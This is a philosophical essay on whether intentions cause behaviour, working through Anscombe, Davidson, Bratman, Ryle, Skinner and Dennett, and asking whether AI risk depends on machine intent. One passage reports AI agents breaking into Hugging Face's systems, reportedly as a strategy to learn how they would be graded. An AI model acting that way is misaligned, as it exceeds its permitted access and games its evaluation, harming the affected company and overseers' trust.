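# Is intent a real cause of behaviour, and does the danger from AI depend on it?

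## What it means to ask whether intent is a cause

An intention is a commitment to doing something or bringing something about. People use intentions to explain what others do, for example by saying that a woman went out because she meant to buy milk. Philosophers call this everyday practice of explaining and predicting people by their beliefs, desires and intentions *folk psychology*. It works well. If the woman's flatmate knows that she means to buy milk and that she thinks the corner shop is shut, he can say with some confidence which street she is on. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about whether the "because" in such explanations refers to a cause, an inner state that makes the body move. The dispute extends to artificial intelligence (AI), where some writers argue that a machine with no intentions cannot threaten anybody.

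Two cases help to keep the questions apart. In the first, a woman we will call the shopper notices at two o'clock that she is out of milk and decides to get some at five. At five she walks to the shop and buys a carton. If roadworks had closed her usual street, she would have taken another, and if the shop had run out of milk, she would have tried the petrol station.

The other case is a software agent that moves through a simulated maze to a marked square. At each step the program receives the layout of the maze and its own position, and outputs one of four moves. A training procedure ran it through many mazes and adjusted its internal numbers to make moves leading to the marked square more likely, so nobody had to write in a route. Researchers call the resulting rule for turning observations into actions a *policy*. If a corridor is blocked, the agent goes round another way. It therefore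 has a *goal* in a thin sense of the word, meaning an outcome towards which a system steers its behaviour, adjusting when circumstances change. Used this way, the word does not imply consciousness or feeling. A program that replayed a recorded list of moves would reach the same square in the same maze, but it has no goal by this definition because it would run into a new wall instead of going round it.

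Does the maze agent also *intend* to reach the square? That depends on what intending is, and the word covers a good deal.

### Three senses of the word

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe introduced the subject under three headings that philosophers still use, and the shopper is an example of each. At two o'clock, still on the sofa, she has an intention for the future, which is to go to the shop at five. At ten past five she is walking there intentionally, which she would not be if a crowd were sweeping her along the pavement. She is also walking with the intention of buying milk, which is her further purpose in walking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main task for a philosophy of intention is to find what unites these three.

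A person can have one of these without the others. The shopper might drum her fingers on the counter intentionally but for no further end. She might never act on her two o'clock intention because the phone rings at five. On some accounts, a person can also do a thing intentionally without intending it. Suppose a man whose job is to pump water into the cistern of a house learns that the water is poisoned, but keeps pumping because that is his job, and the household drinks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him as poisoning the household intentionally, although he neither intended the harm nor wanted it. Anscombe, who invented the example, drew the line differently. If the man says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job, his answer falls outside the range of answers by which she defined intentional action.

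Only some of these senses could name a cause. The adverb "intentionally" describes the walk, and the manner of a walk does not bring the walk about. The natural candidate is the commitment the shopper formed at two o'clock, if she still has it at ten past five and it is guiding her feet. Most philosophers of action, following Donald Davidson's later work, treat that commitment as a mental state and use it to explain the other two senses. A minority follow Anscombe and deny that there is a separate state; they hold that to intend to do something is already to be in the process of doing it. So to ask whether intent is a cause is to ask whether the shopper is in some state, distinct from her walking, that brings the walking about.

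### Desire, consciousness and aboutness

A person can want something without intending to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of someone who wants clean teeth and believes that this takes a visit to the dentist. That person will not go until they also intend to. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that even a person's strongest desire falls short of an intention, because a desire need not involve any commitment to act. Once someone intends to do something, the intention controls what they do, they tend not to reconsider it, and they base further plans on it. For example, a woman who has settled on going shopping at five stops debating it, works out that she needs cash, and tells her sister to ring at six instead. Desires need not fit together in this way. She can want to go out and want to stay in at the same moment, but if she *intends*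 both she has made a mistake. Philosophers mostly agree, though, that anyone who intends to do something, however tedious, wants to do it in at least the minimal sense in which trying to get something is a sign of wanting it.

Consciousness is a separate matter. The shopper may spend the whole walk thinking about a quarrel and still turn at the correct corner. An earlier version of the same encyclopedia entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002), borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a spider crossing a table controls its own legs, and the movements have the purpose of getting it from one place to another. The entry adds the example of a person whose fingers idly work loose a sweet wrapper without the person noticing. Both are goal-directed, but the entry ranks them below full intentional action, in which people commonly adopt a goal after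 weighing their options and are aware of what they are doing and why. Awareness therefore usually accompanies full human intention, but purpose can exist without either. The maze agent plainly does more than a fire burning a log. Whether its behaviour is as purposeful as the spider's or less so is open to argument, but showing that the agent feels nothing would not be enough to settle the question.

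Public discussion of AI tends to blur the difference between feeling and wanting. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), Anika Collier Navaroli quotes the Associated Press's warning to journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". Feeling and wanting are listed together, as though the same evidence bore on both. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) separate them in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*. They set consciousness aside and define intentionality as a profile of behaviour marked by purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence.

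Unfortunately, they call that profile "intentionality", which philosophers have long used to mean the power of minds and mental states to be *about* things, to represent them or stand for them. Franz Brentano brought this idea into modern philosophy in the 1870s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with intention. The shopper's belief that the shop shuts at eight is about the shop, and her fear of the dog at number twelve is about the dog, but neither is an intention. Intentions are one of many kinds of mental state that are about things, and they differ from the rest in their special role in producing action.

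The two questions about the maze agent are loosely related. An intention is always an intention to do something in particular, so if nothing inside the agent is about the marked square, that is strong evidence that it doesn't intend to get there. Finding something that is about the square would be much weaker evidence that it does, since beliefs are about things too. It would still be a striking discovery if this aboutness were the agent's own and didn't depend on an interpreter, the way the meaning of a printed word does. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that if computers had "original" intentionality of this sort, it would be natural to say that they had minds, although some philosophers hope to find its basis in causal patterns that are not mental.

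### Three claims that people run together

Most doubts about intention come from a worry about *reification*, which means treating an abstraction or a label as though it were a thing with causal powers. The average household may contain 2.4 people, but it is a statistic and can't do anything. Sceptics suspect that "her intention made her go" makes the same kind of mistake, by using a noun as if it named a mechanism in the shopper's head. But many general nouns do name real causes. "Traffic jam" is a label for many cars and drivers, and traffic jams make people late. Someone who says that intent is "just a label" still has to say whether it is more like the average household or the traffic jam, and may mean any of three different claims.

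One claim is that intent merely renames behaviour. "She intends to buy milk" then means only that she is doing the sorts of things people do when buying milk, such as heading for the shop, carrying her purse and asking for semi-skimmed. Citing her intention no more explains her walk than citing insomnia explains why a man can't sleep. The psychologist B. F. Skinner made an argument of this kind. On this claim, intentions exist, but they don't cause the behaviour because they are the behaviour, and nothing causes itself.

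Another claim is that intent is many processes rather than one. The brain may use separate mechanisms to notice the empty fridge, choose a time to go, keep the plan alive through the afternoon, start the legs moving and correct a wrong turn, none of which has every property that an intention is supposed to have. These mechanisms are real and have effects, so the claim does not reduce intent to outward behaviour. A person could accept the claim and still think that the mechanisms together deserve the name "intention" and cause the walk.

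The most drastic claim is that intent does not exist. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, but phlogiston turned out not to exist. If intentions don't exist either, "she went because she intended to" is false, whereas on the renaming view it is true but uninformative.

These claims are separate, and two of them contradict each other. If intent is another name for behaviour, it exists whenever the behaviour does, so it cannot also be true that intent does not exist. Nor does evidence for one claim automatically support another. Suppose brain recordings show that the shopper's planning and her first step depend on different circuits. That would support the claim about many processes, but not the claim that "intention" is a word for her outward movements. It would show that she has no intentions only if an intention had to be a single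 thing, which sceptics often assume without saying so.

Another view, easily mistaken for any of these, is that intentions exist and are distinct from behaviour but have no effect on it. Some people took Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s to show that neural processes, not intentions, are the true causes of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most specialists now think this radical conclusion rests on faulty concepts and evidence.

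### The argument about AI

In its simple form the argument runs as follows:

1. Intent is not a real cause of behaviour.
2. An AI system could be a threat to humans only if an intent of its own caused it to act against them.
3. So the fear of a threat from AI is confused.

Writers who make this kind of case in public usually start from a narrower premise, that machines have no intent. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it is not alive (Fortune, 2023). In the same essay, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error" (AIwire, *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen*, 2023). James Lewis, a technology policy specialist writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, holds that machines have instructions where people have intent. He argues that intent would require a machine to decide independently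 to serve its own interests, which he says has never happened.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes the argument in more technical terms in *Computers Don't Want* (2025). He treats any computer as a Turing machine, the mathematician's model of a device that follows simple instructions while reading input and using memory. Such a device can behave in ways that no one can predict from its code, but Fortnow argues that our failure to understand a program is no evidence that it has desires. When an AI system appears to pursue a goal, he attributes this to its training, and he objects that talk of agents "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

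A reader commenting on the post asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, Fortnow's reason for denying that machines have desires may also count against human desires. This is why the shopper has to be considered before the maze agent. Someone who thinks intentions cause nothing even in people can accept the first premise for machines without further argument, but someone who thinks they do cause things in people has to explain what the machine is missing.

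The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. Fortnow worries a good deal about people misusing AI or trusting it too far. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) raises the same concerns and tells readers to worry about the humans and not the machines. Both reject only the idea of a threat that starts with the system itself.

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, attributed the break-in to intent, saying that the models did it as part of a strategy to understand how they would be graded. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, objects that such explanations, taken alone, excuse the designers, and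 he asks what the designers were trying to get the model to do. He does not find the absence of intent reassuring, because a machine whose text opens applications or runs code "has produced action in the world, whether it has intent or not".

The first premise depends on whether intentions cause what people do. That depends on whether the case for intentions as causes withstands the charge of renaming and the evidence from the brain, and on whether something made of many processes can be a cause. For machines, we also need to know what would count as intent. Ward (2024) offers a formal definition of the intention with which an artificial agent acts, and applies it to language models. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point out that the law has never treated intent as a simple report on someone's inner states, and that courts routinely infer or impute it. Given a definition,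 researchers can look for goals inside trained networks, or try to infer intent from what the systems do.

The second premise raises the separate question of what a threat requires. It may require a commitment like the shopper's, or steering like the maze agent's may be enough. Harm could also occur without being aimed at, as it does with the pumper. The argument also works only if "intent" means the same thing in both premises. If the first premise denies only that machines have commitments like the shopper's, and a threat requires only a goal like the maze agent's, then the conclusion does not follow.

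## The case for intentions as causes of action

Suppose the shopper has two reasons for leaving the house at five. She wants to buy milk, and she wants to get away from her flatmate's trumpet practice. She knows that going out would let her do both, but she goes only for the milk. What makes the milk her reason for going, given that she had both desires and both beliefs, and her walk down the stairs would look the same either way?

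The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the difference is causal, because her wish for milk made her go and her wish for quiet did not. His paper, *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (now the opening essay of *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), went against the opinion of the time. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of his contemporaries would not accept even that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" gives a cause of the kneeling. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, traces this consensus to Gilbert Ryle, Ludwig Wittgenstein and their followers, and notes that it broke with a causal picture that had prevailed since Descartes. Davidson's paper did much to end the consensus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant view is that explanations by reasons are somehow causal.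 The *causal theory of action* that grew out of the paper holds that a movement is an action when the agent's reasons or intentions cause it "in the right way", a condition that has given the theory's defenders a great deal of trouble.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson began by defining a *primary reason* for an action as a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. The favourable attitude may be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. The shopper wants to get milk and believes that walking to the corner shop is a way of getting it.

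A reason explains an action only under some descriptions. Davidson imagined flipping a switch and thereby turning on a light, illuminating a room and alerting a prowler. On his view, this is one action with four descriptions. Wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch, but it isn't his reason for alerting the prowler, because he didn't know he was doing that.

So far this tells us when an action makes sense in the light of a reason. But the shopper's walk makes equal sense in the light of the trumpet. The argument for causation starts from there:

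1. A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason.
2. So when we say that she went *because* she wanted milk, we claim more than that she wanted milk, went out, and had something to be said for going.
3. Causation would supply what is missing, and nobody has described another relation that would.
4. Until somebody does, we should accept that her reason caused her to go.

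The third step is a challenge rather than a proof. Davidson himself recommended the causal account "failing a satisfactory alternative", so the strength of the argument depends on how weak the alternatives are.

Davidson's opponents held that a person's reason explains an action by redescribing it so that it fits a familiar pattern. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises his arm to signal a turn. Once we learn that he is signalling, we see the movement in the context of roads and traffic rules, and it is no longer puzzling. Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe actions, but denied that this stops them from being causes. Calling an injury a burn, for example, redescribes it by saying what caused it. Fitting the pattern is also not enough to explain the action. A driver could be approaching a turn, know that he ought to signal and how to do it, and yet raise his arm to wave at a friend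 on the pavement.

### The logical connection argument

The best-known objection to Davidson's view already existed when he wrote. Causes and effects are supposed to be separate things, and we learn from experience which causes have which effects. But we can't say what the shopper's desire is without mentioning what she wants to do. And if she never showed any tendency to get milk when she had the chance, we would doubt that she wanted any. So wanting to do something seems logically connected to doing it. Melden concluded that the desire cannot cause the action, because a cause must be "logically distinct from the alleged effect".

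Davidson replied that logical relations hold between descriptions, whereas causal relations hold between events, however we describe them. Suppose event A caused event B. Then "the cause of B" correctly describes A, and "the cause of B caused B" is true as a matter of logic, but A still caused B. Similarly, "her wanting to buy milk caused her to buy milk" may sound close to a truism, but we could describe the same cause as "what came over her when she opened the fridge" and the same effect as "what the shop's camera filmed at 5.12". No logical relation connects those two descriptions, and whether the one event caused the other is a question of fact.

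He also thought the connection was looser than his opponents supposed. Unlike solubility in water, which is defined by whether a thing dissolves when put in water, a desire has no single test. The shopper's desire for milk can show in her irritation when the shop is shut as well as in her going there.

A further objection was that causes imply laws. If a threat caused one man to hand over his wallet, the same threat ought to have the same effect when the circumstances recur, and explanations by reasons carry no such promise. Davidson accepted that there are no strict laws about reasons, but pointed out that we seldom know the relevant laws anyway. Someone who sees a rock go through a window knows what broke it, without being able to predict which blows will break which windows. A causal claim requires only that *some* law covers the two events under *some* description. If a hurricane reported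 on page 5 of Tuesday's paper causes a disaster reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, we don't go looking for a law about page 5. The laws that connect the shopper's reason with her walk may belong to neurology, chemistry or physics. (Whether the physical description then leaves the mental one with any work to do is a separate problem.)

These replies seem to me to refute the claim that reasons *could not* be causes, but they don't show that reasons are causes. Davidson still depends on the case of the two reasons to show that.

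### Where intentions come in

In 1963, Davidson held that a phrase such as "the intention with which she went out" redescribes her going out in terms of her reasons and does not refer to any state or event. He took the causes of action to be desires and beliefs. His argument is the most influential one for inner causes of action, but taken alone it does not support the claim that *intentions* are among them.

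Davidson changed his mind in the 1970s because people can intend to do something and never act on it. A man may intend to build a squirrel house and never even buy the wood. Since there is no action to redescribe, his intention has to be some kind of state or attitude. If he did start building, it would be strange for that state to vanish. Davidson noticed the same thing when writing the word "action". While he is writing the "a", he already intends to write the "c", and this seems to be the same attitude he might have had just before he started.

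Davidson concluded that an intention is more like a desire than a belief. Some philosophers had said that intending to do something is believing that one will do it, but Davidson pointed out that people can do things intentionally while doubting that they are succeeding. Someone who presses hard on a page in the hope of making ten legible carbon copies may doubt that he is succeeding, but if he does succeed, he has made ten copies intentionally. Reasons for intending also differ from reasons for believing. An approaching squall is a reason for a sailor to shorten sail, but it isn't, without a good deal more, evidence that he will. Davidson also distinguished intending from wanting. To want something sweet is to judge an action desirable in so far as it is eating something sweet, even if it may be undesirable in other ways. To intend the action is to go further and judge in favour of it as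 a whole.

Davidson compared an intention for the future to "an interim report" on what seems desirable, given what one now knows. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Michael Bratman thought this comparison misleading because we drop an interim report as soon as better information arrives but, in his view, don't treat intentions that way.

### Bratman's planning theory

Bratman asks why people form intentions for the future instead of deciding everything when the time comes. He answers that thinking takes time, which is often short at the moment of action, and that people have to coordinate with each other and with themselves from one hour to the next. Deciding ahead helps with both. He then describes what an intention has to do to be useful for this.

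At two o'clock, the shopper decides to go to the shop at five. Because she intends to go, she has to work out how to get there. She could walk, take the bus or accept a lift from a neighbour who is leaving at four. But she already plans to phone her mother at four, so she rules out the lift without considering its comfort and weighs up her preferences only between walking and the bus. In Bratman's terms, prior intentions determine which options are *relevant*, because they would help to carry out the plan, and which are *admissible*, because they fit with the person's other plans.

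If she had merely wanted to go to the shop, she would not have been obliged to work out a route. Her desire would not have ruled out the lift either, because desires can conflict.

Intentions also resist reconsideration, which is the clearest reason to think that they make a difference of their own. Suppose that at ten to five she learns that a supermarket across town is selling milk for 50p less. If she reopened the question, she would choose the supermarket. But she would have to look up buses and ring the sister she has arranged to speak to at six, and suppose she would pay a pound to avoid the bother. Reopening the question would then leave her 50p worse off. Bratman calls this a case in which reconsidering would change her mind but isn't worth it, and he argues that it is reasonable for her to go to the corner shop as planned. She doesn't usually do this sum. Her habits determine whether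 she reconsiders, and they are good habits if they serve her well over the long run.

A second woman has the same desires and the same beliefs about milk at ten to five, but she has made no plan, and she goes to the supermarket. The two women act differently because the first made a decision three hours earlier and has arranged her evening around it. If people do behave like this, their present desires and beliefs don't fully explain what they do. Bratman mostly discusses what is reasonable, so this conclusion also assumes that people keep to their plans about as firmly as he says they should, and everyday experience suggests that they do.

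He identifies intention by its functions and leaves open what carries them out. One mechanism in the brain might play all these roles, or several might share them, which is a question for neural evidence. The theory also applies beyond brains, and the 1992 paper ends with a conjecture about how artificial planners with limited resources should handle reconsideration.

Bratman's theory fits the shopper's plan for the sofa at two o'clock better than it fits quick, unplanned actions. In *Disjunctivism about Intending*, Yair Levy discusses one of Bratman's own examples, in which a ball flies across your field of vision and you reach out and grab it. You did this intentionally, but you had no plan. Bratman suggested that such a catch may carry out a standing policy of protecting oneself from flying objects. Levy asks how this could explain a person's first catch, when they have had no occasion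 to form the policy. He also repeats Richard Holton's point that the benefits Bratman cites come from managing the future, so they can't show that a planlike state is still present during the action. I think Levy is right that quick, unplanned actions need some other account. That would limit Bratman's theory, but the theory would still apply to the shopper, whose case is the one that matters when people worry about long-term aims.

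### The climber and the wild pigs

The causal theory requires reasons to cause an action "in the right way". Davidson took an example of the wrong way from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone, meaning to kill him, and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman's intention caused the death he wanted, yet it seems wrong to say that he killed the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

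David Armstrong suggested adding a requirement that the chain of events roughly match the agent's reasoning. The gunman's reasoning ran from trigger to bullet to wound and did not include the pigs. This requirement may deal with chains that go astray in the outside world, but Davidson then described one that goes astray inside the agent. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. His desire and belief fit what happened and caused it, but he never chose to let go. Requiring that they first cause a desire to loosen his hold doesn't help, because that desire might unnerve him just as badly. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for desires and beliefs to cause an action, and he withdrew a 1963 footnote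 that had been optimistic about reaching a full definition.

Others have kept trying, including Alfred Mele, who proposed that an intention must trigger and sustain a movement directly, not through another action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this was meant to distinguish moving an arm from using it to push the other arm, which is paralysed. Scott Sehon objected that ordinary arm movements fail the test, because muscle contractions come between the intention and the movement, and on Davidson's principles those contractions are themselves actions.

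A more promising repair answers Harry Frankfurt's complaint that causal theorists look at what comes before an action and neglect the agent's control during it. Some causal theorists reply that the relevant cause is an intention that lasts throughout the action and guides it. This seems to separate the two kinds of climber. If the rope had snagged on his glove, a man who was dropping his companion on purpose would have shaken it free, and a man who had merely lost his nerve would not. But the test fails for the ball-catcher. According to Levy, someone who grabs at a ball on impulse will typically not try another way if reaching for it fails. The catcher's arm does make fine corrections, but these happen below the level of awareness, where Levy thinks intentions do not operate.

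Brewer thinks the problem is instead that the climber's letting go depends on the belief and the desire, but not on their being *reasons* for letting go. One could add that any equally horrible thought would also have loosened the grip. This is a good diagnosis, but it doesn't explain what it is for an action to depend on reasons as reasons.

These cases show that causation by a fitting desire and belief is not *enough* for intentional action, but not that ordinary intentional action lacks such causes. The climber's case only works if a wish can make a man's hands open. Levy compares the problem with the long failure to define knowledge as true belief plus some further ingredient, and he favours treating intentional action as basic and undefinable. But something can resist definition and still have causes that we know about. Davidson claimed only to have shown that actions need no mysterious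 acts of will beyond desires, beliefs and movements. If the question is whether intentions cause behaviour, rather than how to define "intentional", I think the climber is a smaller problem than the literature on him suggests.

### What else could the "because" mean?

A rival account has to explain what made it true that the shopper went for the milk and not to escape the trumpet. For Anscombe, intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The question does not apply if the shopper replies "I did not know I was doing that", as she might if someone asked why she was making the stairs creak. But the right sense of "Why?" is hard to define. A man who says he knocked a cup off the table because something startled him has answered *a* question "Why?" with a cause rather than a reason. Anscombe was aware that an explanation of "reason for acting" could be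 circular.

Anscombe's own account explains an action through a chain of answers to the question "Why?" A shopper is putting on her coat because she is going to the shop, and she is going to the shop because she is getting milk. Each answer gives a larger action that the previous one is part of, and none mentions an inner state. The shopper also knows the answers without observing herself. Anscombe compared this practical knowledge to a shopping list, and contrasted it with the list a detective makes while following the shopper. If both lists have milk but the basket has butter, the detective's mistake is in his list, while the shopper's is in what she picked up.

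On this view, the milk was her reason for going because that is the answer she could truly give. This leaves open what makes the answer true. Her sincerity isn't enough, because people can be wrong about their own reasons. In an example of Davidson's, you want to save Charles pain, and you also want him out of the way. You poison him and believe you did it to save him pain, but you may be wrong about which motive made you do it. A follower of Anscombe can look instead to the wider course of the action, but must then explain why the wish for quiet, which fits the walk just as well, was not part of her reason.

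Alvarez describes a position between the two camps. One can agree with Davidson that the "because" is causal and still deny that reasons are mental states that do the causing. If I water my plants at dusk, my reason is that water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine, which is a fact about water, not about me. Likewise, the shopper's reason would be that there is no milk. This view has trouble with mistaken beliefs. If there was a carton behind the orange juice all along, it is not a fact that there was no milk, and we seem to have to say that she went because she *believed* there was none.

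In *Teleological Realism* (2005), Sehon argues that explanations of action don't cite causes at all. Their basic form is "she went out *in order to* get milk", which cites the outcome she aimed at, not an earlier state that caused her to go. Sehon answers Davidson's challenge by asking what she would have done if things had been different, such as whether she would still have gone if the walk would bring her milk but also take her past a brass band. For Sehon, the right explanation is the one that makes the best rational sense of her across all such cases. Stoutland sets out and criticises this account in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*.

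This does separate the milk from the trumpet. But people also ask "would she still have gone if ...?" when they are looking for causes, so Sehon needs a reason to think that the answers reveal something else. He also admits that physical science will not explain why human beings reliably act in ways that suit their goals, which he treats as a brute fact. The causalist can at least begin to explain this by saying that people contain states that steer them. Stoutland objects that someone who waves back at a friend acts for a reason but need not be trying to achieve anything by it. Although he rejects much of Davidson's model, he thinks that everyday explanations of action are often causal, in a broader sense that does not require strict laws.

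Sehon's account would be hard for machines to satisfy, because he requires an agent's goals to have some value from the agent's own point of view. By that standard he counts cats as agents but not wasps or heat-seeking missiles, and the maze agent probably wouldn't qualify either.

Russell (2021) makes the most direct challenge to intentions as causes in *The Myth of a State of Intending*, which takes up the minority view that there is no separate state of intending. On this account, an intention is an action in its preparatory stage. Someone who intends to bake bread and is out buying flour has already begun baking it, and when she kneads the dough she has moved on to the part that produces bread. Her know-how links the parts, because she knows how to bake bread *by* buying flour and *by* kneading dough, and she is now exercising that knowledge. Russell uses this to explain the same facts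 as Bratman. People who intend to do something tend to work out how and to avoid conflicting plans, because these are ways of preparing to do it. They tend not to debate whether to do it, because that isn't a way of preparing.

In place of Davidson's "because", Russell offers the relation of a whole to its parts. The shopper goes down the stairs because she is buying milk, and going down the stairs is part of buying milk. But she also knows how to escape a trumpet by going down the stairs. Something must determine which piece of knowledge she is exercising, and a cause would be an obvious candidate. A further difficulty is that if she dozes off between three and four, she still intends to go to the shop at five, though she is not preparing for anything. Russell could reply that actions have pauses, as when we say truly of a sleeping novelist that she is writing a book. Even so, something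 about the sleeper has to last through the pause if she is to carry on when she wakes, and Davidson and Bratman would call it her intention.

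## The charge that intent only renames behaviour

A sceptic can reply that calling whatever lasts through the shopper's nap an "intention" explains nothing. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in the last scene of *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), where examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium puts people to sleep. He answers in mock Latin that opium contains a *virtus dormitiva*, a "dormitive virtue", and they applaud him. But a dormitive virtue is just a power to put people to sleep, so his answer only restates what he was asked to explain.

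According to the *relabelling charge*, citing an intention does the same. Set out as two questions and answers, it looks like this:

1. Why did she go to the shop? Because she intended to.
2. How do we know that she intended to? Because she went.

Someone who can say only this much about the shopper knows one fact about her, that she went, and has stated it twice.

### Skinner's explanatory fictions

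B. F. Skinner made this charge against mental explanations in general in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; reissued by the B. F. Skinner Foundation in 2014). He wanted psychology to relate what an organism does to its surroundings and its history, especially the consequences of similar behaviour in the past. He thought talk of inner causes got in the way. Skinner wrote that "He eats" and "He is hungry" describe a single set of facts, as do "He plays well" and "He has musical ability". He called it dangerous to explain one statement in each pair by the other, because people then think they have found the cause and stop looking.

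Skinner also noted that whatever a person does, somebody can credit that person with a mental process that has exactly the properties needed to produce it. He took this ease as a sign that the process was fictional.

Elsewhere in the book, Skinner makes a different objection. If we want to predict whether a guest will come, he points out, it doesn't help to be told that the guest will come if he wants to, because predicting what he will want is no easier. Similarly, it doesn't help to be told that we can get an animal to drink by making it thirsty unless we also learn how to make it thirsty. Once we know that (keep water from it for a day, say), we can leave thirst out. "The objection to inner states is not that they do not exist", he writes, but that they are irrelevant to an account of how behaviour depends on things outside the organism.

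The two objections contradict each other, because the second implies that thirst causes drinking and the first rules that out. If thirst is another description of drinking, it can't also be a link in a chain that runs from going without water, through thirst, to drinking. If it is a link in that chain, it causes the drinking, just as the middle domino in a row knocks over the next one.

We can leave out the inner state that links events to the shopper's behaviour, but we then have more connections to learn and can predict less. Suppose that any of three events can get her going: she finds the carton empty, her flatmate leaves a note, or her sister rings to ask for a rice pudding. Suppose also that after any of them she tends to check when the shop shuts, turn down a lift at the wrong hour, and set out at five. Without an inner state, we have nine connections to learn, one for each pairing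 of an event with a response. With a single state in the middle, we have six, three leading into it and three leading out. The state also lets us predict how she will respond to a new event. If a recipe in a magazine makes her check when the shop shuts, we can expect it to make her turn down the lift as well, though we have never seen a recipe have that effect. If the prediction failed, that would be evidence that no single state was at work, whereas a mere second name for her behaviour could not be wrong in this way.

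### Dispositions and what lies behind them

Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher whose followers Davidson was arguing against, had a subtler view. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he attacked the picture of the mind as a "ghost in the machine", in which hidden mental events cause our visible movements. If an action is voluntary only because an act of will came before it, he asked, was the act of will voluntary too? If so, it needs another act of will before it, and so on without end. If not, it is hard to see how it makes the action voluntary.

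Ryle held that many mental words describe *dispositions*, meaning what somebody tends to do or would do if the occasion arose. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck, not that some event occurred inside it just before it broke. Similarly, to say that a man boasted out of vanity is to say that he takes whatever chances he sees to win admiration, and that this was one of them. It does not mean that he felt a pang of vanity before he spoke. Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, lists this "hypothetical analysis" of dispositions among Ryle's achievements, and the ghost in the machine among his failures.

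Ryle's analysis gives the relabelling charge little support, although people often count him as a supporter. A glass can be brittle for forty years without breaking, so "brittle" is not another word for breaking. If the shopper's intention is a disposition, it likewise includes things she would have done in other circumstances, such as taking a detour if there had been roadworks. She can also have the intention while sitting on the sofa, when there is no walk to rename.

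Ryle denied that the disposition is a further cause, alongside the stone that hit the glass. He may be right, but the glass has a structure that makes it brittle, and calling it brittle gives us a reason to look for that structure. Even the dormitive virtue is less empty than Molière made it sound. The claim that opium has a power to cause sleep attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to the warm room or the patient's faith in his doctor, and it could have turned out false. In the early nineteenth century the pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner looked for the part of opium that had this power and isolated morphine. In the 1970s researchers found the brain receptors that morphine binds to. Molière's candidate made a true claim but didn't look for what gave opium its power, and Skinner was right to warn against that habit.

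### What breaks the circle

The two answers about the shopper are circular only if her going is the sole evidence that she intended to go. Usually there is other evidence. At three o'clock she told her sister she would be out at five, and she wrote "milk" on the back of an envelope. This evidence existed before the walk and would still exist if she had broken her ankle on the stairs and never left.

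Knowing her intention also lets us predict more than the walk. She will have her purse with her, she will be annoyed if the shop is shut, and if she meets a neighbour carrying two cartons she may ask to buy one. Some of these predictions cover conditions in which nobody has seen her. If her usual street is closed, she should take another, perhaps one she has never used. A label that summed up her past walks would give no reason to expect that.

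Some explanations by intention fail this test. Suppose a man forwards an embarrassing email to his whole office, and a colleague says that he meant to. If the colleague has no evidence except the forwarding, "he meant to" only renames it. If the colleague also knew that the man had typed in the addresses one by one, or had asked a friend the day before how many people would see the email, the explanation would rest on more than the forwarding. The charge therefore works against particular explanations that rest on the act alone, but not against explanation by intention in general.

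Answering the charge of circularity shows that an intention is distinct from the behaviour it explains, but not yet that it causes the behaviour. A falling barometer is distinct from the storm and predicts it well, but does not cause it.

### Dennett's reply to Skinner

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett took up Skinner's case in "Skinner Skinned", a 1978 essay included in *Brainstorms* (1981). He agreed that some psychologists had relied on dormitive virtues. Early behaviourists themselves explained why rats explore mazes by giving them a "curiosity drive", and explained aggression by a reservoir of aggressiveness. But some explanations that cite beliefs and desires are not empty in this way. For example, Tom is on the uptown bus because he wants to go to Macy's and believes that it is uptown. An empty explanation would credit him with a special affinity for uptown buses. His actual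 desire and belief are about the store, not the bus, and we can also use them to predict what he would do if he learned that the store had moved downtown.

Dennett found a better objection in Skinner's writings. The explanation of Tom's journey assumes that he is intelligent enough to put his desire and his belief together, so it can't explain what his intelligence consists of. Dennett compares this to a designer who is asked how a chess computer worked out its move and replies that it recognised that its opponent couldn't counter-attack without losing a rook. That may be a fair account of the move, but it doesn't explain how a machine can recognise anything.

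Dennett concludes that psychology can't *end* with beliefs, desires and intentions. On his reading, Skinner concluded that it can't use them at all, which doesn't follow. Geneticists worked for years with the idea of a gene as whatever passes on an inherited trait, and they made real discoveries before anyone knew what genes were made of. Psychologists can likewise describe what an intention does and leave its mechanism for later, provided they don't treat that description as the end of the inquiry.

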